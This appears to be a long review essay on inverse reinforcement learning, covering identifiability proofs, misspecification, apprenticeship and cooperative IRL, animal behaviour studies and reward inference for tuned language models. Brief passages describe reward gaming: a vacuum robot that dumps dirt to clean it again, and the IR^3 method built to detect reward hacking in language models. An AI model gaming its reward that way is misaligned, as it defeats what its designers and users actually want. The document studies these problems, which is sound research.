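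One remedy is to infer the agent's beliefs as well as its reward function. Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate a person's beliefs about the dynamics from the person's actions. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) assumes that agents act optimally according to their own internal model of the task, which may be wrong. In the driver's case, the observer would estimate both the traffic jam the driver expects and the driver's love of the sea, and would need the radio's traffic reports as well as the routes.

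### Can one learn the reward and the planning together?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, without further assumptions, an observer can't learn both an agent's reward and how it plans from its behaviour. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward and the planner $p$ is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

Any reward fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns that policy. A change of sign is the most awkward case. A rational agent with rewards (0, 0, 1) goes to room 3, and so does an agent with rewards (0, 0, −1) that plans as badly as possible. The two agents still behave identically if room 3 closes or someone rearranges the doors. Amin and Singh's experiments could separate rewards by varying the environment, but no environment can separate these two rewards when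 the planner is also unknown.

Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they found three absurd pairs that are about as short as any:

- a planner that always returns $\pi$, with a reward of zero,
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does and 0 otherwise,
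- the second pair with both signs flipped.

Flipping both signs in the true pair also adds very little length. If the observer can't exclude any reward, every policy a machine could follow has a loss of at least half the worst possible under some reward.

The argument has a gap because it shows that the absurd pairs are at most slightly longer than the true one, not that they are shorter. A program can compute $\pi$ from the true pair and build the others from it. But if the shortest program for a person's behaviour computes it from their actual reward and way of planning, a search for the shortest explanation would find the true pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann think this unlikely, though they present it as a conjecture, because a full account of human bias has to include details such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. A similar argument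 would also undermine the use of simplicity to choose between theories in physics, where a "law" that just lists everything that happens is hardly longer than the list.

The change of sign is less vulnerable to this objection, because two minus signs add a few bits at most and which version is shorter depends on the programming language. The controller makes Kalman's cost for the reactor as small as it can. Somebody who read that number as a reward would have to conclude that the controller plans as badly as possible. Nobody can tell from behaviour alone which reading is right, and people read the number as a cost because they assume that a competent-looking agent is trying to bring about the result it gets.

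Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs of this kind *normative assumptions*. They argue that people must share many of them, since people often agree about who is being irrational. The assumption that agents do better than chance by their own standards removes the flipped pair, but not every absurd one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three listed pairs, but a combination that uses the first pair in half the states and the second in the rest could still pass.

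An observer can also try to infer an agent's goals by looking at how it makes decisions internally. In a poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe that her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him and believe that his are. If her decision procedure computes the odds from the cards and calls when they favour her, she wants the money. This only helps an observer who knows which part of her brain does the computing and what it represents.

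Someone who just wants to predict Alice doesn't have to choose among the compatible pairs, because they all give the same policy. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* says that people ascribe preferences to each other in order to satisfy them, and for that the sign of the preferences matters a great deal.

### How much error does a slightly wrong model cause?

No model of a human being will ever be perfect, so in practice it matters whether an approximately right model gives an approximately right reward. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists the three models behind most IRL algorithms, which are perfect optimality, the formula with $\alpha$ (known as Boltzmann rationality) and maximum causal entropy. For each model, Skalse derived exact conditions on how far an agent may depart from it before the inference goes wrong. These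 results build on Skalse's work with Alessandro Abate, which began with *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

Some departures from the behavior the observer assumes are harmless. In the noisy version of the three rooms, an observer who assumes twice the true amount of noise only infers rewards that are all twice as large.

Other departures from optimal behavior can distort the inferred rewards. The noisy agent with rewards (0, −10, 1) enters room 2 about once in 28,000 moves. If it also stumbles through a random door on one move in a hundred, the probability of each move changes by less than half a percentage point, but the agent enters room 2 about once in 300 moves. An observer who doesn't know about the stumbling infers rewards of about (0, −4.9, 1), which halves the agent's aversion to room 2. Suppose a machine using these inferred rewards could either leave the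 agent in room 1 permanently or take a gamble with a one-in-eight chance of trapping it in room 2 and a seven-in-eight chance of trapping it in room 3. The machine would take the gamble, although the agent would rather stay in room 1.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured how far the inferred reward was from the true one, and concluded that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They considered small changes to the observed policy, like the stumbling, and wrong values for parameters such as the discount factor.

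A 2025 paper by the two deals with agents that, like Alice, don't discount exponentially. Even an observer with the right model of such an agent generally can't infer enough about its reward to work out which policy would be best for it.

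## Was the recovered reward meant as an explanation or as a goal for a machine?

A woman cooks dinner for herself every evening. An observer watches her shop and cook, and works out a reward function that fits her choices, with some weight on flavour, saving time and avoiding waste. The observer can use it to explain why she makes soup on Fridays, or to predict what she will cook when tomatoes are cheap. An engineer can give the same reward to a robot in a restaurant so that it cooks as well as she does, or to a robot in the woman's kitchen so that it acts on her behalf.

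A reward recovered from a cook's behavior could be used to explain her choices, reproduce her skill or help her, and each use requires something different. If the reward penalizes waste, but she doesn't mind waste and makes soup because she likes it, the explanation is false even if it predicts every meal. A restaurant copying her cooking could still use that reward as long as the food is good. A robot helping in her kitchen needs a reward that does more than fit her past meals, because she has never had a helper before and might behave quite differently with one.

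### What Ng and Russell wanted the reward for

Ng and Russell gave both explanation and machine skill as reasons for recovering a reward. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* lists apprenticeship learning, by which a machine acquires "skilled behavior", before the study of natural systems. The paper itself puts natural systems first and describes the reward as an unknown "to be ascertained through empirical investigation". Their other motive is to build an "intelligent agent that can behave successfully in a particular domain", which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* quotes.

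Ng and Russell also wrote that the reward function often gives "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy does, and that it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient quotes. A description of behaviour has to be true of the agent, whereas a definition of a task sets the standard for doing it well. If a cook regularly burns the onions, a full description of the cook's behaviour includes the burning, and a definition of good cooking leaves it out. The two coincide for a flawless expert, so Ng and Russell, who assumed an optimal agent, did not have to choose between them.

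Russell's 1998 question is closer to pure explanation, since it doesn't specify a use for the answer. But the argument that a reward transfers better than a policy, which later authors trace to Russell, matters most to someone who plans to give the reward to another agent.

In 1998 the emphasis was mostly on explaining behavior, but by 2000 the recovered reward was also meant as a goal for a machine. Ng and Russell had in mind a machine that learns a skill by watching an expert perform a task and then performs the task itself. Neither their abstract nor the passages that later authors quote propose that a machine should adopt human values or look after the expert.

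Teachers of the subject have kept these purposes separate. Slides from McGill University list scientific inquiry, apprenticeship learning and the modelling of other agents, "both adversarial and cooperative". A bidder at an auction who works out what a rival wants will use that knowledge to beat the rival, so inferring someone's goals accurately doesn't imply a commitment to help them. The Brown University slides list two purposes for IRL: understanding why people act as they do, and optimising the same reward on different hardware. They place "advising people on good choices" under a separate practice, utility elicitation.

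### Copying the expert without learning the reward

Four years after the first algorithms, Abbeel and Ng (2004) pursued the engineering goal in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and produced a method with a guarantee. They wanted a machine to perform a task about as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward. They assumed that this reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, where each feature lies between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. The expert tries to maximise this reward but need not succeed.

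As in the trajectory algorithm of 2000, a policy's value depends only on its expected discounted total of each feature. Abbeel and Ng called the list of these totals the feature expectations, $\mu(\pi)$, so the value is $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Write $\mu_E$ for the expert's list and suppose that the machine finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose list is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. For any permitted weights $w$,

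$$\left|w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E\right| \;\le\; \|w\|_2\, \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The true weights are among the permitted ones, so the machine earns almost as much true reward as the expert, although nobody knows what that reward is.

A car can match the expert's totals without driving the same way. Suppose an expert spends half of every motorway trip in the middle lane and half in the right lane. A car that tosses a coin before each trip to choose one of those lanes, then stays in it, spends the same average time in each lane and so earns the same expected reward under any weights on the lanes. The guarantee doesn't apply if the expert changes lanes out of boredom and boredom isn't among the features.

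Abbeel and Ng adapted the rounds of the 2000 algorithm to find a policy with matching totals. They maximised the expert's smallest lead over the rival policies, rather than the sum of the leads, as Ng and Russell had done. With rivals A and B from the earlier example, this rule puts all the weight on the second basis function, and the expert leads both by 1. The search stops when no weights give the expert a lead of more than $\varepsilon$ over every rival.

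Abbeel and Ng proved that the search ends after a number of rounds that grows roughly as $k/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also proved that

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$. With three features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 1 on totals that can reach 10, that comes to about 2,900 demonstrations for 95% confidence. The bound is very cautious. In a driving simulation they used a single demonstration of two minutes.

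They first tried the method on a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 blocks, with rewards on a few of the blocks. A learner that copied the expert's action wherever it had seen one, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations than the IRL method to perform nearly as well as the expert. This supports the claim that a reward is succinct, because 64 weights replace a separate action for each of the 16,384 squares. The comparison favours the IRL method, since the true reward was a weighted sum of the features that the algorithm received.

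In the driving simulation, the car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than the traffic, and sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. One of the two researchers drove in five styles. The "nice" styles avoided other cars, the "nasty" ones aimed for them, and the middle-lane style ignored them. The table shows the approximate share of time the car spent in collision, and the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the learned policy.

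| Style | Collisions, demonstration | Collisions, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, nice | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

Both demonstrators in the last two rows spent 6% of the time in collision, but the recovered rewards suggest different explanations. In the "nasty" row, the weight on collisions is the largest of the six that Abbeel and Ng print for that style. In the middle-lane row, it is tiny compared with the 0.81 weight on the middle lane. The rewards therefore separate a driver who wants to crash from one who doesn't care. But Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory makes guarantees only about performance, not about the weights, and they say only that the values "generally make intuitive sense". Nobody had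 written down a true reward for these styles, so the weights could not be checked against one.

They also suggest in a footnote that the true reward drivers maximise is perhaps their "personal happiness". If so, an algorithm given only lanes and distances cannot represent it, and even accurate weights would describe how lanes and collisions contribute to something the model leaves out.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* treats the recovered reward as a classifier. One part of the system looks for a score that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the machine's attempts so far, and the other part looks for behaviour that the score can't distinguish from the expert's. On this reading, the reward is a tool that the machine can discard once the imitation is good enough. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) reports that researchers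 who continued the work of 2000 tried to characterise the possible rewards, while most of the newer algorithms aimed at a policy close to the demonstration and put less emphasis on the actual reward.

The learner may even be a person. *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes experiments that used rewards inferred from two expert players of a web game to teach other people. Every target in the experts' games was worth one point, so any differences between the targets' inferred rewards came from how the experts played. The researchers doubted that observation alone can show what somebody finds rewarding, and preferred to treat inferred rewards "simply as information about behavior".

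Apprenticeship learning also does not assess whether the expert is worth copying. The algorithm reproduced the "nasty" driver as faithfully as the "nice" one. The engineer judges what is good when choosing the demonstrator and, under Abbeel and Ng's procedure, may also inspect the finished policies and pick an acceptable one.

### A robot that works for somebody

In 2016, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, made the aim of serving a person part of the mathematics. The paper starts from a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running had better be sure its purpose is the one they want. That purpose is easy to get wrong. In an example from Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig, a vacuum robot that earns a reward for each act of cleaning will dump the dirt and clean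 it up again, over and over.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in trying to solve the problem by having a robot watch people, infer their reward function and adopt it. The obvious one is that a robot that watches someone drink coffee in the morning would learn to want coffee itself. The robot should instead have the fixed aim of maximising the *human's* reward, and get better at this as it learns what that reward is.

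The flaw doesn't show up in apprenticeship learning because the machine takes the expert's place. A car that has learned to avoid collisions replaces the driver, so "this car hits nothing" is the right goal for both. A kitchen robot, however, works beside the person it learned from. As long as she is the only one who acts, a reward for "the one who acts has coffee" and a reward for "she has coffee" fit her behavior equally well.

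The other flaw is that ordinary IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching, which is a poor way to teach. Someone who wants a robot to make coffee would teach it better by showing it where the spare beans are and what to do when the pot has been on the hot plate too long.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe a game with two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward in every round. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows, and the robot starts with a probability for each possible value of $\theta$. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions. Neither is rewarded separately for teaching or learning, but the human teaches and the robot learns whenever doing so raises their total reward.

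Problems in which two decision-makers hold private information are usually extremely hard to solve computationally. Here the only private information is $\theta$, which lets Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to a problem for a single agent that can't see the whole state. The robot then needs to remember only its current beliefs about $\theta$. They concede that the reduction assumes someone could program both players with a joint plan, which is impossible when one of them is a person.

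In their example, a robot makes office supplies for a woman whose preferences it doesn't know. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.49$, she slightly prefers staples, and her options lead to the following results.

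| She makes | Value to her | The robot then makes | Value to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

If the person considers only her own turn, the expert choice is to make two staples. A robot that assumes she is acting this way learns that she prefers staples but not by how much, so it makes too many. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains about 4 from the robot's. The same holds for any $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Averaged over all possible tastes, teaching the robot this way raises her total only from 69 to about 69.3. The example therefore proves that expert demonstrations can be the wrong choice, but it doesn't show that they reduce her total by much.

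It also makes her behavior harder to explain. A psychologist who watched her make one of each without knowing about the robot would conclude that she values paperclips and staples exactly equally. Her choice makes sense only to an observer who knows she is teaching.

In a larger test, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a simulated human steer a robot around a grid, after which the robot started from a random square and acted alone. In an expert demonstration, the human steered straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that square's location. In an instructive demonstration, the human steered the robot through both areas of high reward. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones, and its estimate of the reward was closer to the truth.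 The effect was large and statistically clear, but the teacher was an algorithm that knew how the robot would learn, which a real person would have to guess.

Russell probably did not originally intend IRL as a way to make machines helpful. These aims are easy to read back into the earlier work because he took part in both. Steinhardt and Evans write that people, "most notably" Russell, have proposed IRL as a way to learn human values for AI safety, which fairly describes his later position. But the 2016 paper, which cites both the 1998 abstract and the 2000 algorithms, only calls IRL "certainly relevant" to aligning machines with people's values. It then argues that classical IRL is the wrong formulation and proposes a cooperative game instead. Russell would hardly have needed this replacement if he had meant IRL for that purpose all along. Hadfield-Menell's 2021 thesis, *The Principal-Agent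 Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise distinguishes such games from "more traditional approaches to preference learning like inverse reinforcement learning".

### Does explaining her choices tell a machine what to do for her?

Suppose the observer has correctly inferred a reward that fits all the cook's evenings, with most of its weight on a good meal at seven o'clock. A robot given this reward has the meal ready when she comes home. This serves her well if she wanted the meal, but if she cooks because she enjoys an hour at the stove, the robot has taken that hour away.

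Her past behaviour can't show whether she values the cooking or the eating. As long as nobody else could make the meal, the two always came together, so a reward on either fits equally well. This is degeneracy again, and the ambiguity was harmless until the robot changed the environment by being able to cook for her. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the related point that the reward is inferred from behaviour in existing environments, and considers this an acute problem for IRL.

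The same work objects more generally that IRL and its cooperative successors treat facts about what people do as norms for what a machine should do, crossing the philosophers' gap between "is" and "ought" through "a modeling choice".

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build in the robot's duty to help by making its payoff equal to the human's reward, rather than deriving that duty from anyone's behaviour. The robot then uses behaviour only to learn what the human wants. Most people reason in much the same way when they buy a present for a friend.

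The reply doesn't address the assumption that the reward which best explains someone's choices also measures what is good for her. Alice put off her paper until the last day, but she would not be grateful to a machine that helped her do so. Some rewards explain behaviour accurately but should not be a machine's goal at all. The "nasty" driver's reward gives collisions a positive weight, so a robot that maximised it would help him hit other cars. The game has only one human, so the other drivers count only if he cares about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups of people with competing objectives as an interesting extension but do not pursue it.

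Russell's later answer, in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, was that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences. It should be uncertain at first what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. As *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) summarises the argument, treating objectives as fully specified leads to systematic misalignment.

Hadfield-Menell shows that uncertainty about what an outcome is worth gives a machine an incentive to seek supervision. Suppose the kitchen robot thinks it 80% likely that the cook just wants dinner, so that having it ready is worth 1 to her, and 20% likely that she loves cooking, so that having it ready is worth −2. Going ahead is worth $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$ on average. Asking first is worth 0.8, because she will say no if she would rather cook. A robot certain of her reward would gain nothing by asking.

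The calculation assumes that she answers correctly. If she gives the wrong answer one time in three, asking is worth no more than going ahead. So Russell's proposal still relies on inferring what is good for her from what she chooses, using her corrections as well as her cooking. Corrections are probably better evidence, since they directly concern the machine's plan.

The proposal also depends on which rewards the machine considers possible. If every reward on the robot's list values only the finished meal, the robot will ask her about salt but never whether she would rather cook. *The Specification Trap* calls Russell's framework the strongest of its kind and argues that it "reduces closure but does not eliminate it". Hadfield-Menell's thesis supports this point with a formal result about a robot that follows a person's orders but may deviate from them. If the robot's model omits something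 the person cares about, the robot keeps making mistakes however long it watches.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Russell's principles "ambitious" and takes a more modest approach. People first name the values that matter in a domain, and algorithms then learn how to measure each value and how much weight each agent gives it. In a kitchen, someone would have to list "enjoys cooking" as a value before an algorithm could learn how much it matters to the cook.

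## Has inverse reinforcement learning explained real animals and people?

Biologists have adopted the idea of inferring an animal's reward from its behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) list studies from 2014 onwards on rats in a square arena, pigeons in a flock, and migrating shearwaters, seabirds whose males and females seem to prefer different routes.

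Researchers usually fit a reward to part of their recordings and check how well it predicts the rest. Passing this check shows that the model captures a regular pattern, but a rule copied from the animal's behavior could pass too. A reward should predict behavior better than a copied rule when the environment changes, as it did for the driver whose coast road was closed. Few of the studies below test this.

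### Worms on a temperature gradient

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. On a surface that is warmer at one end, worms that have been well fed at 20°C head for that temperature, while worms that have starved at 20°C avoid it. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018), Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues studied how the worms steer. They tracked 80 to 150 worms at a time for an hour on plates covering 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C or 20 to 26°C.

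A worm doesn't know where it is on the plate, so position would be a poor choice of state. Yamaguchi and colleagues used the temperature $T$ and its rate of change $dT$, because they knew that a pair of neurons called AFD responds to changes in temperature. They modelled the worm's movements as

$$\pi(s' \mid s) \propto p(s' \mid s)\, e^{v(s')},$$

where $v$ is the value function and $p$ describes a worm that just keeps crawling in roughly the same direction. If such a worm were equally likely to enter a warmer or a cooler state, and the warmer state had a value higher by 1, the real worm would enter the warmer one 73% of the time. The reward follows from the values:

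$$r(s) = v(s) - \ln \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, e^{v(s')}.$$

Dvijotham and Todorov had shown that behaviour uniquely determines the reward in this restricted class of MDPs. But $p$ has to be right. If worms naturally wander more than the model assumes, the fit will treat some of the wandering as a preference.

For fed worms, the value function peaked at 20°C with no change in temperature. It favoured warming below 20°C and cooling above it. It also favoured a constant temperature everywhere, which fits the worms' known habit of crawling along lines of equal temperature. However, a worm that has stopped also feels a constant temperature, and the two state variables, temperature and its rate of change, do not distinguish it from a worm crawling along such a line. For starved worms, the value was lower at 20°C than at nearby temperatures, and steering no longer depended on the rate of temperature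 change.

Yamaguchi and colleagues checked the result in several ways. A model with both state variables predicted held-out movements better than one with temperature alone. Simulated worms that started at 15, 20 or 25°C gathered near 20°C. When the researchers scrambled the temperature records 1,000 times and refitted the model, the patterns they had found did not appear by chance. The model is not useful for explaining sharp turns, because worms spend far more time crawling smoothly.

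Yamaguchi and colleagues came closest to testing their model in a changed environment when they compared it with older experiments. Worms crawl in circles on a plate with circular temperature zones, and the value function inferred from straight gradients favours this. But biologists already knew about the circles. For the starved worms, the researchers fitted a new value function instead of predicting the behaviour from the old one, so this part of the study describes the effect of hunger without testing the model.

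### Mice in a dark maze

In an experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021, mice roamed a maze of 127 nodes in the dark for seven hours. Ten were thirsty and could get water from a port at the end of one branch, at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten were not thirsty and had no port. The mice also explored for no obvious gain, which makes the maze a good place to look for unknown rewards.

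A fixed reward is a poor model of a thirsty mouse, since the mouse drinks and is then less thirsty. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, therefore let the reward for node $s$ change with time $t$:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s).$$

Each $u_k$ is a "goal map" that gives every node a reward, and the weights $\alpha_{k,t}$ change slowly. In the model, the mice choose their moves by the usual noisy formula. From 160 trips by the thirsty mice, the method recovered two maps, one with a high reward at the water port and the other at the entrance, which the mice used as home. The water map had the larger weight at first, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. The model predicted 40 held-out trips much better than maximum-entropy IRL with a fixed reward.

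The algorithm found the water without being given its location, which is a real success. Water was also the only reward in the maze whose location the experimenters could verify. The other group's second map, which Ashwood and colleagues call "explore", gave a low reward at home and a higher one across much of the maze. Adding the same constant to the reward everywhere doesn't change preferences, so a mouse that is mildly drawn to everywhere except home is mathematically equivalent to one that dislikes home. The map also had a peak near the entrance, but calling the whole pattern curiosity is an interpretation.

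Ashwood and colleagues had selected trips that resembled one another and left out roughly the first 25 by each mouse. Ke and colleagues used much rawer data from the thirsty mice, cut into 238 stretches of 500 steps. In their model, a mouse switches between hidden modes, each with its own reward, which can depend on both the current and previous nodes. Three modes fitted the data best, and the researchers named them water, home and explore.

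In the explore mode, the model assigned a mouse already at the port a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, and assigned 0.7 to a mouse arriving from elsewhere. It had picked up a consequence of a rule the experimenters built into the maze, that the port won't give any more water for 90 seconds. It also predicted the held-out fifth of the data better than versions without memory of where the mouse had just been.

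All of these predictions concern the same maze. The log-policy reward described earlier reproduces any noisy policy exactly without identifying its purpose, so accurate predictions of held-out trips can't show whether a mouse is pursuing a goal or repeating a habit. The maze branches like a tree, with a single direct route to each end. Opening a gap between two branches would help tell a goal from a habit. A mouse that wanted water should start using the shortcut once it had found it, whereas a rule copied from its earlier trips would not include the gap.

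Other researchers have judged recovered rewards by eye. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) recovers rewards that change over time and plots them in settings with a finite number of states. A plausible plot is weak evidence that the rewards are correct, because people easily invent explanations for a map with a few bright spots.

Critics had argued that IRL assumed a single purpose and could not handle an animal that was still learning. *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses both criticisms. Mice hunting crickets switched between a small set of objectives during a trial. In mice learning a labyrinth with cues, the inferred rewards changed as learning progressed. The models predicted actions that had not been used to fit them, and generated longer stretches of behaviour that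 reproduced key features of the animals' performance.

The learning result is harder to interpret than the hunting one. Suppose a mouse wants water just as much on the tenth day as on the first, but behaves differently because it has learned which cue leads to water. A model that treats the mouse as knowing the maze all along, and lets only the reward vary, will wrongly attribute the change to what the mouse wants. To distinguish learning from a change in desire, an observer needs a model of what the mouse believed on each day.

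### Bees with a known reward and agents with false beliefs

Ng and Russell's example was a bee weighing nectar against distance, wind and predators. *Buzz, Choose, Forget* (Claeys, Kerjean and Loubes, 2025) does not infer those weights. Each of the 80 honeybees made 22 to 40 visits to a Y-shaped maze with visual stimuli in both arms. The arm with more stimuli held the reward, and the rewarded side changed at random. The model scores a correct choice as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the reward is an input, as it was in the 1995 bee model.

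The unknown is how each bee learns. Claeys and colleagues compare its recent record of mistakes with those of four simulated learners:

- one that usually picks the side that has paid best so far,
- one that also gives extra credit to a side it has tried less often,
- one that learns to use the stimuli,
- one that chooses at random.

Only the third learner can solve the task. At each trial the algorithm follows whichever learner best matches the bee's recent choices, and Claeys and colleagues count how often its choice differs from the bee's. Matching worked best with a memory of about seven trials, or fewer in bad weather.

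*Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) treats fitting learning models to such repeated choices as a special case of IRL, and by that definition the bee study counts. But the study can't show what bees want, because its model fixes rewards at 0 and 1. If cold or wind made sugar less attractive relative to the effort of collecting it, the change would have to appear in the model as something else, such as a shorter memory.

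*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* infers an agent's rewards and beliefs together. In its test task, a "firefly" appears briefly in a virtual world, and the agent has to travel to where it was and stop, with only a noisy sense of its own speed. An agent that keeps stopping short might think it has travelled further than it has, or might find the last stretch not worth the effort. The method computes good policies for many possible agents with different beliefs and costs, then looks for the agent whose policy makes the recorded moves most probable.

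The method recovered the right parameters for simulated agents, within the error expected from limited data. The researchers eventually wanted to apply it to the experiments in which neuroscientists give real animals the firefly task. They warned that a good fit to a real animal would not prove that the animal belongs to the family of agents they had considered.

### Do drivers' rewards transfer to new trips?

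The Pittsburgh taxi study from 2008 provides some of the best evidence that a reward inferred from human behavior can carry over to a new situation. Ziebart and colleagues tested their reward weights on trips they had not used for fitting. A rule such as "turn left at this junction" doesn't help predict the route of a driver who is going somewhere else, so the predictions depended on the weights. The weights predicted the routes somewhat better than the assumption that drivers take the fastest one.

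But the streets stayed the same during the test. A stricter test would close a bridge, predict the detours from the old weights, and compare them with the new GPS records. Rust had wanted to make the same kind of prediction for a change in engine prices, but prices had barely moved in his data.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* quotes a favourable assessment of a related use, in which engineers infer costs from expert drivers and use them to steer self-driving cars in unfamiliar environments. This is evidence that the inferred costs are useful in new places, but weaker evidence that they match the drivers' own costs, because a car can drive well with costs that differ from any human driver's.

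Choosing features is harder when the question is about values. *Culturally-attuned AI* uses IRL to study altruistic values in a cooking game. The features include the player's position relative to the stove and a bridge, whether the player has an onion, and whether an onion is on the bridge. The researchers chose them because they carry useful information for the task. A player's generosity can affect the inferred reward only through features like the onion on the bridge. A neural network with 200 hidden units turns the features into a reward, so there is no short list of weights to read, unlike in the taxi driver study.

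### A language model whose training reward is known

Arora and Doshi describe a common measure of accuracy that compares how much true reward the observed agent and the recovered policy would each collect. Researchers can't calculate it for a mouse because they don't know the mouse's true reward, but they sometimes know the true reward for a trained language model.

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) tests IRL on a language model whose true reward is known. The researchers trained a reward model on comments labelled for toxicity, then used it to fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model so that its responses score higher. They then applied IRL to the tuned model and compared the inferred reward with the original. This comparison can show which properties of the true reward IRL recovers, and researchers could use the same set-up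 to find out how IRL fails.

A language model's text also reflects everything it learned before this tuning. An observer who treated every regularity in it as a goal might infer a fondness for commas. *IR$^3$* (2026) avoids this by explaining only the change from an earlier model $\pi_0$ to the tuned model $\pi_E$. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, it assumes

$$\pi_E(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

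where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now mix one response from the tuned model with several from the earlier model. The probability that response $i$ is the one from the tuned model is

$$\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}.$$

Both $Z(x)$ and the earlier model's probabilities have cancelled. To find $R$, the researchers train a network to pick out the tuned model's response. With two candidates and a reward gap of 2, the network should give the higher-reward response an 88% probability of being the tuned model's.

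The formula for $\pi_E$ has the same form as the one for the worms, with the earlier model in place of the aimless crawling. The researchers can sample from this baseline, while Yamaguchi and colleagues had to assume theirs. Some ambiguity remains, because adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes nothing in the second formula. The method can therefore show which of two answers to the same question the tuning favoured, but not how answers to different questions compare. *IR$^3$* is meant to detect reward hacking, where a model scores highly without doing what its designers wanted, and does not need to recover the exact training reward.

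### Is the reward only an "as if" description?

A sceptic can accept that an animal behaves *as if* it were maximising the inferred reward but deny that anything in its brain corresponds to that reward. The chemical reactor from the discussion of Kalman illustrates this possibility. When deviations from the target temperature grow at rate $a = 1$, a controller with a gain of 4 is optimal for a cost that weights deviations eight times as heavily as effort. But the controller only multiplies the temperature error by 4, without storing a cost function or the weight of 8.

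The difference becomes visible when the reactor changes. If a new catalyst doubles $a$ to 2, an agent minimising the old cost would raise its gain to about 5.5, while the simple controller would stay at 4. An observer who then fitted a new cost to the controller would get a weight of zero on deviations and might report that it no longer penalised them. Both fits would be perfect, but together they would give a false account of the controller, which had not changed. Fitting a separate reward to starved worms, or to each stage of a mouse's learning, carries the same risk.

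The first reply to the sceptic is therefore that an inferred reward can predict new behaviour. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* illustrates this with a simulated agent in a maze. An observer who has inferred the reward from the agent's path can predict its new path after someone moves the walls. If such predictions repeatedly held for an animal, it would no longer be much of a criticism to say that the animal only acts "as if" it were pursuing the reward, since researchers could use the reward to predict what they could not predict from the recorded behaviour alone. The rewards inferred for taxi drivers pass a mild version of this test. Researchers have not yet done it with the worms or the maze mice.

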